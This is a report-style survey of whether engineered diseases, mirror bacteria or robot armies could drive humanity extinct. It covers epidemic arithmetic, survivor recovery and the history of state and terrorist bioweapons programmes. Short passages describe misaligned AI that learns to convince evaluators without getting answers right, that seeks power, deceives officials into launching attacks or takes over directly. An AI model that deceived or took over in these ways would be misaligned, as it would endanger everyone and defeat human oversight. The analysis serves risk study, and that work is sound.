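# Biological Weapons and Autonomous Robot Forces as Routes to Human Extinction

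## What extinction would require, and who could bring it about

A biological weapon is a disease agent or toxin released on purpose to cause illness or death. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human decision once activated. Some analysts argue that a disease deliberately altered or designed by people or artificial intelligence (AI) systems could kill every human, or leave the survivors permanently under someone else's control. They make the same argument about a robot force, which is a large body of armed machines, in the air or on the ground, that can fight or police with few or no human soldiers. This section considers whether either could end humanity and how anyone would come to use it.

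Interest in both questions has grown with AI. Hundreds of AI researchers have signed a statement that lists the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it does not describe how extinction would happen. A scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that causing human extinction would not be easy. RAND published its own study of the subject in 2025.

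### Three outcomes

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that mass death, the fall of civilisation and the loss of human control are separate dangers, though public discussion often treats them as one. In this failure-mode analysis, dated October 2026, they trace the steps by which AI could contribute to the worst outcomes and consider what might stop the process at each step. They do not estimate how likely any outcome is.

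Extinction means that no humans remain. A plague or a war that killed seven billion people would not be extinction, because more than a billion would still be alive. Humanity would also not yet be extinct if a few scattered survivors remained who could not sustain a population. Whether they died out would depend on biology and on the technology they had left.

Collapse of civilisation is a large and lasting loss of the organisations, industry, technology and institutions that keep the present world running, while people remain alive. Sienicki and Sienicki set no numerical threshold for it, but they distinguish how long a collapse lasts from whether societies can reverse it. A collapse might last centuries and still end in recovery, which need not bring back today's states or machines. A collapse is irreversible only if people have permanently lost the capacity to build a viable future.

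Subjugation is the outcome in which humans survive but permanently lose the power to decide their future, whether to a ruling group or to AI systems. A dictatorship that falls after fifty years does not count, however brutal it is. Subjugation need not involve mass death or even poverty. Sienicki and Sienicki call a closely related outcome permanent human disempowerment, in which people may remain numerous and prosperous but can no longer change the direction of their civilisation. They do not specify how influence would be divided among people. Martin calls the version with human rulers totalitarianism in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk. In this version, the adherents of a harmful ideology use AI to gain rule over all or nearly all people, who have no means of resisting.

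Evidence for one of these outcomes does not establish another. Convincing evidence that an engineered pandemic could halt trade, close hospitals and bring down governments would point to severe disruption and perhaps collapse. It would not show what would happen to people who lived far from the outbreak or depended little on the systems that failed. Human populations are widely dispersed and some would adapt, so an argument that extinction would follow has to identify a further mechanism by which they too would die out. Extinction could also come without a separate stage of collapse, and a country whose people and power stations survived a war intact might still be subjugated.

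The claim that a collapse would be permanent needs separate support. If survivors have not rebuilt by some date, that shows only that recovery is slow. Showing that recovery is impossible would require explaining why no realistic way to rebuild remained.

Sienicki and Sienicki put the accounting into a short formula. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. Let E be the event that at least one of the permanent outcomes occurs (extinction, irreversible collapse or disempowerment), and let Q be the probability of avoiding all of them once C has happened. Then:

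P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

With invented numbers, if the chance of a catastrophe were 10 per cent and Q were 95 per cent, the catastrophe route would contribute 0.5 per cent. The last term covers outcomes that arrive without a disaster, such as a gradual loss of control, and an analyst who drops it assumes it is zero. Multiplying the separate chances of avoiding extinction, collapse and disempowerment will not generally give Q, because the three can overlap and share causes. Q can also mislead on its own. A measure that prevented mainly the milder catastrophes would make the world safer overall but lower Q, because the catastrophes still possible would be harder to survive on average.

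The formula follows from the ordinary rules of probability and does not explain causes. It shows that we can conclude little about extinction from a high P(C) without an argument for the value of Q. The paper concerns AI, but the point applies equally to a plague or drone army that involves no AI, since survivors pose the same difficulty whoever launches the attack.

### The chain from weapon to extinction

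*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the course of an extinction risk into three phases: it starts causing damage, it reaches the scale of a global catastrophe, and it reaches everyone. Each phase has a layer of defence that blocks most risks: prevention in the first, response in the second and resilience in the third. A finer division is useful for weapons, because many exist that nobody uses and because an attacker may work against the defences. For a weapon to cause extinction, five things would have to happen.

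| Link | What has to happen | What remains if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Someone produces a weapon capable of the harm | A hypothetical danger, which later research might make real |
| Use | Someone decides to use the weapon, or loses control of it | A stockpile or standing force, with a continuing risk of accident, theft or a change of policy |
| Reach | The weapon reaches nearly everyone | A local or regional disaster, possibly with millions of deaths, and unharmed populations who can help |
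| Failure of defences | Medicine, isolation, armed resistance and other measures do not stop it | A global catastrophe with heavy losses, which societies eventually bring under control |
| No recovery | The remaining survivors die, or cannot recover | A smaller humanity, perhaps after generations of collapse, with its future still open |

Humanity goes extinct if the survivors die too. If they live but cannot recover, the result is irreversible collapse, or subjugation if someone or something holds lasting power over them.

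It is some reassurance that all five events must happen. If each independently had an even chance, all five would happen about 3 per cent of the time. But the events are not independent, because an attacker who wants everyone dead will consider reach, defences and survivors from the start. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that seemingly separate defences may also fail together if they rely on the same communications, institutions or sources of information. The events can also overlap, since defences operate throughout and the outcome may become permanent while the catastrophe is still under way. Preventing an event that one route to extinction requires blocks that route, but other routes may not require that event.

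Subjugation can require much less than this. A force that people believe they cannot resist may rule them without killing many, so threatening nearly everyone could be enough. Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a route that involves no attack. People hand important decisions to automated systems because the systems seem more capable or reliable, the institutions through which people could challenge those decisions weaken, and eventually people have no realistic way to take the decisions back. Humans might keep formal authority throughout. Delegation alone is not subjugation, since people routinely delegate while keeping the ability to change the arrangement.

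### How the two weapons differ

A contagious pathogen multiplies and spreads by itself, so whoever releases it does not have to deliver it to each victim. However, they cannot steer it or call it back, and they may die of the disease themselves. Operators can steer robots for as long as the control systems work, and can order them to spare some people, guard a border or stop, but somebody has to build, power and deliver every robot.

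A robot force would have more obvious difficulty reaching everyone, but medicine, isolation and differences between victims could still keep a disease that spreads well from causing extinction. An attacker who hopes to govern the survivors has good reason to want a robot force and little use for a disease, which nobody can direct.

### Four ways in which use could come about

A government, organisation or individual might want mass death for its own sake, or might be willing to cause it to gain power. They may use AI as a tool, and it could help them without malfunctioning.

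Rivalry or error may also lead states to use these weapons when nobody wanted that as an end in itself. Two states that fear each other may both build up weapons, and then a laboratory accident, a false alarm or an automated response may set off an attack. People would still have made the decisions that allowed it.

AI plays a more active part in the two remaining ways, which both involve AI agents. A simple chatbot answers a question and stops, whereas an AI agent chooses intermediate steps, carries them out, checks the result and continues without a person approving each stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines an agent as a system that can adaptively perform complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. An agent may create files, act on the web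 or pass work to other agents. It doesn't need a body to affect the world if people have connected it to services through which it can act.

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this can happen. Developers may specify a goal that only approximates what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A system may also learn the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

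These small experiments show that unintended goals can arise, but they are far from showing that such goals would lead to an attack. To connect the two, some researchers propose that more resources, continued operation and freedom from interference would help a system achieve many different goals, so a capable agent might seek them without any hostility towards people. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this argument as conditional. Whether it holds depends on the particular system and its constraints, and it does not imply that every capable AI would seek power.

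An AI agent, a misaligned AI and an autonomous weapon are different things, though one machine could be all three. An autonomous weapon may run on fairly simple software. If it attacks the targets its commander intended, it is not misaligned, however many people it kills.

Extinction could come about in two further ways. First, an AI may persuade or deceive people into releasing the disease or launching the machines. The AI might be misaligned, or it might be following the instructions of another person who wants the deception. Second, an AI may act through equipment, accounts or machines under its control, so that no human takes the decisive step. If one or more AI systems seized decisive power over humanity in this way, that would be an AI takeover.

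Other authors classify the scenarios differently. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts them by who, if anyone, intends the killing. Martin separates misuse, where human decisions are the main cause of the catastrophe, from takeover by a misaligned AI. If an AI tricked officials into ordering an attack, the case would be hard to place in Martin's scheme, because humans would have made the decision but would not have made it without the deception.

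The distinction matters because different safeguards apply. A threat of retaliation may restrain a government that wants to survive, but it does little to restrain a group that wants everyone dead, and it may increase the danger between rivals who each expect an attack. Officials whom an AI might deceive need an independent way to check what it tells them. Where an AI could act through its own means, the risk depends heavily on how it is deployed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to how critical the connected systems are, what resources and channels the AI can reach, and what it is permitted to do. A single event could also combine several of these ways, for example if an AI gave a false warning to a government that already expected its rival to strike.

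## Whether a disease could kill everyone

An epidemic usually ends before it has infected everyone, even when nobody tries to stop it. This is true of deadly diseases as well as mild ones, and a standard equation gives a rough estimate of how many people would escape infection.

### The arithmetic of survival

Epidemiologists describe how well a disease spreads by its basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and nobody changes behaviour. If R0 is 3, the first case infects three people, those three infect nine, and so on. Growth slows as fewer people are left to infect. Once two-thirds of the population have caught the disease, two of the three people a new case would have infected have already had it, so each case infects only one more on average. The epidemic then shrinks, but it still infects many more people because so many are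 ill at its peak.

The final-size equation gives the share of the population infected by the end, A:

A = 1 − exp(−R0 × A)

Suppose a share A of the population catches the disease and each of those people exposes R0 others. The average person is then exposed R0 × A times over the whole epidemic. If exposures fall at random, the chance of never being exposed is exp(−R0 × A), where exp is the exponential function. The share of people who escape the disease is 1 − A, so 1 − A = exp(−R0 × A). Because A appears on both sides, the equation is usually solved by trying values of A until the two sides agree.

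If 8.2 billion people mixed evenly and took no precautions, a disease with an R0 of 3 would infect about 94 per cent of them and leave roughly 490 million uninfected. With an R0 of 6, only about 0.25 per cent, or roughly 20 million people, would escape infection. These people would survive even if every infection were fatal. Their number falls quickly as R0 rises, so the equation does not rule out extinction for every conceivable disease.

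Some people may also survive infection. A RAND scientist points out in Scientific American that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive (820,000 of 8.2 billion). This assumes that the disease infects everyone. If it had an R0 of 3 and spread as the equation describes, the 490 million people who never caught it would also survive.

The equation rests on several assumptions, and they do not all err in the same direction.

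| Assumption | What may differ in reality | Estimated deaths are |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else | People mostly meet the same family, neighbours and colleagues, and some communities have little outside contact | Too high |
| Nobody takes precautions | People stay at home, close borders and wear masks | Too high |
| Everyone is equally easy to infect | Some people have partial or full immunity | Too high |
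| Every infection kills (added for the worked example) | Some people recover | Too high |
| There is one epidemic, which ends for good | The disease returns, or another follows it | Too low |
| People catch the disease only from other people | Animals, soil or water also carry it | Too low |
| Survivors do not replace the contacts they lose when others die | Survivors gather and meet as many people as before | Too low |

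The last assumption matters because, in the equation, deaths protect the living. A contact that would have been with someone now dead cannot pass the disease on. Survivors would lose that protection if they moved together and each kept meeting as many living people as before. In the simplest model where they do this, a disease with an R0 above 1 that killed everyone it infected would eventually leave nobody alive. Real survivors could hardly keep up their old number of contacts in a nearly empty country, and many would avoid company. Still, the worked example's figure of hundreds of millions of survivors depends partly on how people behave.

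### Why a disease would miss people

People's bodies respond differently to the same infection. About 1 per cent of people of northern European descent have inherited two copies of a gene variant that makes them highly resistant to the most common forms of HIV. The variant already existed when HIV appeared. If only one person in 100,000 were resistant to a disease, that would still be 82,000 people worldwide. However, nobody can know in advance how much resistance people would have to a new disease, and there might be none.

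Deadliness may limit spread. Rabies kills nearly everyone who develops symptoms, but it almost never passes from one person to another. Many biologists have argued that a pathogen which kills its host quickly loses chances to infect others, so evolution should favour milder strains. The best-known example is myxomatosis, a rabbit disease that the Australian authorities released in 1950 to control rabbit numbers. At first it killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years less deadly strains had become the most common, because rabbits infected with them lived longer and had more time to spread them. The rabbits also evolved resistance, and they are still numerous in Australia.

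Biologists disagree about how general this trade-off is. Smallpox killed around 30 per cent of the people it infected and remained that deadly for centuries. Evolution also takes time, so a new disease could kill a great many people before a milder strain replaced it, and the trade-off would mainly protect those still alive by then.

Isolation can also protect people, and it depends less on the biology of the disease. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the governor of American Samoa kept ships and their passengers away, and the territory recorded no influenza deaths. In neighbouring Western Samoa, where a ship with sick passengers had docked, the disease killed about a fifth of the population. Several Pacific island countries kept COVID-19 from spreading among their people until 2022, by which time most of their adults had access to vaccines.

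The RAND author in Scientific American describes communities that isolate themselves as the key limitation on extinction by disease. But a community has to isolate itself before the disease arrives and feed itself for as long as it stays closed. Many could not feed themselves for long without imports.

Some groups are already isolated. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean refuse contact with outsiders, about a thousand people spend each winter at research stations in Antarctica, and submarine crews spend months at sea. But none of these groups can be relied on to preserve humanity. Peoples who have long lived apart often have little immunity to common diseases and may suffer badly if one reaches them, and Antarctic stations and submarines depend on supplies from elsewhere.

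A refuge is a place prepared for a group to live apart until the danger has passed. It might be a sealed shelter with supplies, or a whole country. Researchers who have ranked island countries as refuges favour Australia, New Zealand and Iceland, which can close their borders and produce much of their own food or energy. A small shelter would protect few people, but they could have the tools, seeds and medical knowledge that scattered survivors might lack.

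Protective equipment could let people keep working while a disease was spreading. A respirator, a close-fitting mask that filters air, can work against an airborne disease that nobody has identified yet, because its filter catches particles physically. Unlike a vaccine, it does not have to be developed first. If the workers who run power stations, water systems and food deliveries had enough respirators, a deadly epidemic would be less likely to make those systems fail. In the first months of COVID-19, many hospitals did not have enough respirators even for their own staff.

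### What past epidemics show

No recorded epidemic has come close to killing everyone. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population. The Black Death, an outbreak of plague, killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, and the population took well over a century to recover.

The heaviest known losses followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas. Epidemics may have killed as much as 90 per cent of the indigenous population, and war, enslavement and hunger added to the deaths. Several diseases arrived over a few generations among people who had never been exposed to any of them. Many communities disappeared, but indigenous peoples as a whole survived and now number in the tens of millions.

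This record is only partly reassuring about natural disease. No one could have written a history that ended in human extinction, so the record is biased towards survival. Conditions have also changed since 1348, when people had no vaccines and did not know what caused plague. Air travel can now carry a disease around the world in a day.

Infectious disease has rarely helped drive other species extinct. It contributed to about 3.7 per cent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. That figure may be too low, since biologists seldom get to examine the last members of a species.

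One of the clearest cases of extinction by disease is that of the two native rat species on Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean. They vanished within a few years of a ship bringing black rats there in 1899. Researchers later tested museum specimens for a blood parasite that black rats carry, and found it in some native rats collected after the ship arrived but in none collected before. In 1996, a parasite killed the last known members of a species of Polynesian tree snail at London Zoo, after an introduced predatory snail had wiped out the wild population. The largest losses are among frogs and other amphibians. Biologists have linked a skin fungus to declines in about 500 species, of which they presume about 90 extinct, although others have questioned the evidence for part of that total.

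Most of these animals were much easier to wipe out than humans would be. The rats lived on one small island, the last snails in captivity, and many of the frogs in only a few mountain streams. Several also lived alongside other animals that carried the disease and survived it, so the infection continued even when its victims had become rare. A disease that passes only between members of one species spreads less easily as that species becomes sparser. Humans live on every continent and can recognise a disease and change their behaviour. But the amphibian fungus crossed oceans and infected hundreds of species, so living across a wide area does not fully protect a species from an infection that persists in the environment.

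### The argument from deliberate design

Those who think extinction possible reply that natural epidemics are a poor guide to an engineered pandemic. Natural pathogens evolve to reproduce, and killing their hosts does not in itself help them do so. Someone designing a pathogen to kill would not be bound by the limits that evolution imposes. They might also release several pathogens together, so that people who resisted or escaped one could die of another. The RAND author and his colleagues concluded, according to Scientific American, that a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly 100 per cent of people.

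Outsiders cannot easily check this claim, because a convincing demonstration would be dangerous to publish. If the claim is right, variation in immunity and the trade-off between deadliness and spread offer much less protection. Isolation would lose less of its protective value, because a disease cannot kill people it never reaches. People who escaped one agent by living apart would tend to escape the others for the same reason, so multiplying the separate survival rates would underestimate the number of survivors.

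A designer also could not test a disease on all of humanity, and would have to guess how it would behave across billions of different people. Once released, the pathogen would evolve and might become milder, but nobody could count on that happening in time. People who put the risk fairly high, such as the philosopher Toby Ord, give considerable weight to what design might achieve, while sceptics such as the philosopher David Thorstad ask for better evidence that it could overcome the barriers.

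### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are a separate case, because the danger would not depend on infection passing from person to person. Nobody has made these bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules all known life uses. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, a property called chirality. Known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms throughout. They could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all these molecules at once.

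In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making mirror bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They included specialists in immunology, ecology and synthetic biology, which is the design and construction of biological systems. Some of them had made creating mirror bacteria a long-term goal of their own research, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious.

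Adamala and colleagues worry most that mirror bacteria would evade immune defences. The immune system recognises an invader when immune molecules fit the invader's molecules, much as a glove fits one hand and not the other. Many immune molecules would not fit mirror molecules. Experiments on mirror proteins support this. The body has difficulty cutting these proteins into the fragments it uses for recognition, and they do not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system removes them. If it could not remove mirror bacteria, they might multiply and kill their host. Adamala and colleagues expect many animals and plants to have the same weakness.

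Viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack mirror bacteria. The mirror bacteria could then persist and spread in the environment, and people would be repeatedly exposed to infection from their surroundings, however few other people were ill. R0 and the final-size equation would therefore be of little use in estimating how many people would escape infection. The bacteria could reach a community through soil, water or wildlife even if it closed its border to travellers. A sealed refuge would help only while it stayed sealed, and it might never be safe to leave. Any survivors might also lose their crops and livestock.

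Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They do not predict human extinction, but they argue that even a bacterium with fewer hosts could do unprecedented and irreversible harm. They judge neither laboratory containment nor built-in safeguards reliable enough to justify making such an organism.

Medicine would offer some help. According to *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, published by the World Health Organization (WHO) in February 2026, most existing antibiotics are handed, so only a few could be expected to work, and no vaccine would be ready. Scientists should be able to develop new drugs and vaccines for people, but making and distributing enough of them quickly would be very difficult. Protecting every vulnerable species and the wider environment would probably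 be impossible.

The critics dispute both how close the danger is and how large it would be. Zhu (2025), who works on mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, argues in Nature that creating a mirror organism is far beyond present science. He also questions whether experiments on single proteins can predict how a whole bacterium would behave. Bacteria carry complex carbohydrates whose handedness is less uniform than that of proteins or DNA, so a mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror molecules do. Zhu accepts that scientists should not create dangerous organisms of either handedness, but he thinks it is too early for moratoria on basic research and would prefer rules that change as knowledge accumulates. His field could lose funding under broad restrictions, but his knowledge of it also makes his doubts about feasibility worth taking seriously.

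In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) accept part of the argument about immunity. They think the immune system would have some defence, because some natural bacteria have coats containing mirror-form amino acids and animals can make antibodies against them. But another important part of the immune response probably could not work, and they would not want to rely on what remained. They also raise the possibility that mirror life already exists unnoticed, in which case other organisms may be able to cope with it. They have no evidence that it exists, and conclude that the risks of making mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits.

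Researchers also disagree about whether mirror microbes could find enough food in nature. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life*, summarising a report in New Scientist, describes a modelling study in which the microbes would struggle to survive because they could not digest most ordinary nutrients. Other researchers replied that the study may underestimate the risk. Adamala and colleagues had already considered the problem, and think that many environments contain enough nutrients that have no handedness to let mirror bacteria grow.

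Experiments on mirror molecules could settle some of these questions without anyone making a mirror organism. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine held a workshop on the subject in September 2025. Its proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record individual views rather than a consensus. Opinions varied widely on how the immune system would respond, and one speaker said that significant evidence needed to assess the threat was lacking. Participants suggested testing mirror components in animals or in laboratory-grown tissue.

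Scientific and public bodies have nonetheless moved towards preventing the creation of mirror life:

- At a meeting in Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that, as Think Global Health quotes it, "mirror life should not be created" unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.
- The UK government's science advice note *Mirror life*, based on a discussion among experts in January 2025, asks regulators to distinguish clearly between single mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines, and organisms that can reproduce.
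- The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called for international "red lines" in March 2026. UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* describes the risks of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high".
- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports.
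- In July 2026 the US government prohibited federal funding for a category of research that includes creating mirror organisms. The rule appears in ASPR's *U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), ASPR being the health agency responsible for emergency preparedness.

These measures leave gaps in the law. A ban on federal funding does not cover all private research, and The Straits Times notes that no binding global prohibition exists. Scientists also disagree about how much of the earlier research to restrict, since some of it has medical uses. There is probably time to decide, because both Adamala and colleagues and WHO say the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away, although the scientists writing in The Straits Times warn that recent progress may have shortened that period. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists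 who issued the 2024 warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

### Whether the survivors could recover

If a disease left some people alive, humanity could still die out later. The minimum viable population is the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied survival after a collapse of civilisation for the Forethought Foundation, puts it at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. A RAND researcher writing in Scientific American gives a more cautious figure of a few thousand. A smaller group would not necessarily die out, but inherited disease would become more common. Rodriguez cites an estimate that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

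These thresholds apply to people who can find one another. If a disease killed 99.99 per cent of people at random, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors and most villages would have none. The same number of survivors in communities that had escaped the disease through isolation would have much better prospects, because whole families would be alive together with their homes, farms and skills.

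Rodriguez asks whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction, within about a generation. She defines collapse as the failure, for more than six months, of effective government and nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport and communication systems. She thinks extinction is exceedingly unlikely if a catastrophe kills half of humanity but leaves buildings and climate intact, as a pandemic might. She thinks it very unlikely if 90 per cent die and there is also heavy damage and severe climate change, and fairly unlikely if 99.99 per cent die, with extensive damage and a temporary change in climate.

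In Rodriguez's account, survivors could live for a time on the food left in shops and storage. In the first case, it would last between about a year and a decade, and people could use those years to learn to farm, hunt and fish. Many would already have these skills. Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, and expects more than 50 million of them to keep the land, tools and knowledge they need even if modern systems fail.

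City dwellers who survived a plague might still die because they could not feed themselves. Rodriguez describes the Franklin Expedition, in which more than 100 fit and well-supplied explorers became stranded in the Arctic and died because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. But the Inuit lived through the same winters, and a world with many kinds of community would probably contain some that knew how to live where they were.

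The number of separate groups is central to her argument. Suppose 8 million people survive in separate groups, each with a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that they all die out is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of groups.

| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | Practically zero |
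| 10,000 | 800 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45 per cent |
| 1 million | 8 | 92 per cent |

The figures in the last two rows are high only if a group of 100,000 or a million people would almost certainly die out, an assumption Rodriguez finds implausible. A drought or a war might destroy one group, but the others would usually survive.

Rodriguez expects extinction to become more likely than not when the death toll reaches somewhere between 99.999 per cent of people, leaving about 80,000 alive, and 99.9999 per cent, leaving about 8,000. In the worked example with an R0 of 6, 20 million people would escape infection, about 250 times the higher figure of 80,000. She calls her work a first step and bases parts of it on a few hours of reading and interviews with experts, so the threshold is a judgement and could be far off. She also does not address whether survivors would rebuild an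 industrial society.

The assumption that groups of survivors would live or die independently is weaker for disease than for most catastrophes. An infection that lingered in animals or the environment could threaten every group at once, and mirror bacteria might also destroy the crops they all depended on. Rodriguez adds that survivors might avoid strangers for fear of infection, so groups too small to last on their own might never join together. Survivors would eventually have to end the isolation that had protected them, and they would have to judge when it was safe to do so.

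## Who has sought biological weapons, and why so few have used them

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports no evidence that any state programme has directly tried to develop or use a biological weapon capable of ending humanity. Many states and a few groups and individuals have sought less destructive ones. Few ever used what they made, and known attacks have killed far fewer people than the great natural epidemics.

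### States

The wish to destroy a whole people with disease is older than modern biology. In 1763 the British commander Jeffery Amherst urged a subordinate to spread smallpox among Native Americans to "extirpate" them. About a hundred Native Americans died in the Ohio Country that year, but it is unclear how many of those deaths the plot caused, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Germany targeted animals with disease in the First World War, and Japan caused a plague epidemic in China in the Second. Estimates of deaths from Japan's biological attacks range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand.

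Most states that started programmes later gave them up. Britain let its offensive work lapse in the 1950s as it acquired nuclear weapons. President Richard Nixon ended the US programme in 1969. His advisers doubted that biological weapons would be much use in battle, and the United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A cheap weapon of mass destruction would also help weaker countries more than a superpower, so the United States stood to gain from a ban. South Africa closed its secret programme in the 1990s as apartheid ended. Iraq gave up its programme under pressure from UN inspectors after losing the 1991 Gulf War.

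The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, partly under cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. *Doomsday Cults and Engineered Apocalypse* (Davies, 2021) describes more than a dozen clandestine laboratories employing 9,000 scientists at the programme's height. Estimates that include support staff reach about 60,000. Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the United States was cheating too. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered an end to it. The US government says that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

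The deadliest known accident in the Soviet programme was in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Outside scientists could not settle the question until the early 1990s, when they found that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant. Anthrax hardly ever spreads between people, so the leak did not start an epidemic. But the programme also worked on smallpox, which is contagious. A smallpox outbreak in Soviet Kazakhstan in 1971 killed three people, and some later accounts trace it to a weapons test.

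### Groups and individuals

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had a great deal of money, thousands of members and several trained scientists. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that a final war was coming and that his followers would survive it. Between 1990 and 1995 the cult repeatedly tried to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. These attempts caused no known deaths. Aum killed people with sarin instead, a chemical nerve agent that does not multiply or cause an epidemic. Its sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 killed eight people, and its attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 and severely injured 50, by Transformer's count.

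The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory, had sent them alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A US National Academies review later found that the science alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from. Investigators suggested that Ivins wanted to revive support for an anthrax vaccine he had worked on. If they were right, he wanted to frighten the country and had no interest in killing on a large scale.

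Other attackers have had even smaller aims. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, hoping to keep voters away from a local election in Oregon, gave 751 people food poisoning, though nobody died.

### Why use has been rare

People who spread a disease as a weapon can also catch it. By one account, Japan's biological attacks during a 1942 campaign in eastern China made more than 10,000 of its own soldiers ill and killed about 1,700. This danger, often called blowback, is greater for diseases that spread more easily. A disease that could cause human extinction would also reach the attacker's own army, families and allies, so a government that wants to survive has the strongest reason to avoid such a weapon.

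Even apart from the risk of blowback, commanders have found these weapons of little use. An infected soldier can keep fighting until he falls ill, which may take days. Nobody can predict how far an outbreak will spread, and an army cannot safely occupy ground where people are still catching the disease. States with nuclear weapons already had a threat that was faster and more certain.

Law and morality also discourage use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of biological weapons in war, and the 1972 Convention bans possessing them. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, counts an inherited cultural prohibition among the main obstacles in CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole*. It is hard to say how much the prohibition deters by itself. It did not stop the Soviet Union from building weapons, and the governments that obeyed it mostly had practical reasons to do so.

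For small groups, Endy puts more weight on skill. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that is learned by doing and hard to pass on in writing, and he compares acquiring it to a trade apprenticeship. Aum's failures fit this account, since the cult had money and educated members but could not make its biological weapons work. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* counts the idea that amateur biology will equip terrorists as one of the field's "myths". That judgement predates AI systems that can coach people through technical work, and researchers are now studying how far such coaching can replace tacit knowledge.

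Few people want to cause mass death, and few of those who do would be able to. Transformer notes that US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes a Swiss project that brought together scientists from more than 30 academic institutes. Only one participant had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse, and most rated the risk as very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. However, scientists may be inclined to think well of their colleagues, and a small sample would be little help in judging a danger that could come from one person in millions.

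Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in a million wants to kill as many people as possible and one in 100,000 has the skill to make a biological weapon. If intent and skill were unrelated, the expected number of people with both in a world of 8.2 billion would be 0.08, so there would probably be none. If the skill spread to one person in 1,000, there would be about eight. But intent and skill are probably related. Years of scientific training may put off or expose people who want to do harm, which would shrink the overlap. A group can also recruit the skills its leader lacks, as Aum tried to do, which would enlarge it.

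### What could still lead to a worldwide release

The philosopher Émile Torres has studied omnicidal agents, people who would destroy humanity if they could. In *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018) and related work, Torres asks who would press a button that ended the world. Some believers in an approaching apocalypse might, because they think destruction has to come before a better world. A few radical environmentalists who regard humanity as a disease of the planet might too, and so might people who think the only sure way to end suffering is to end all life capable of it. Torres also includes people with private grudges against humanity. One of the two gunmen in the 1999 Columbine school shooting wrote in his journal that he wanted to kill mankind.

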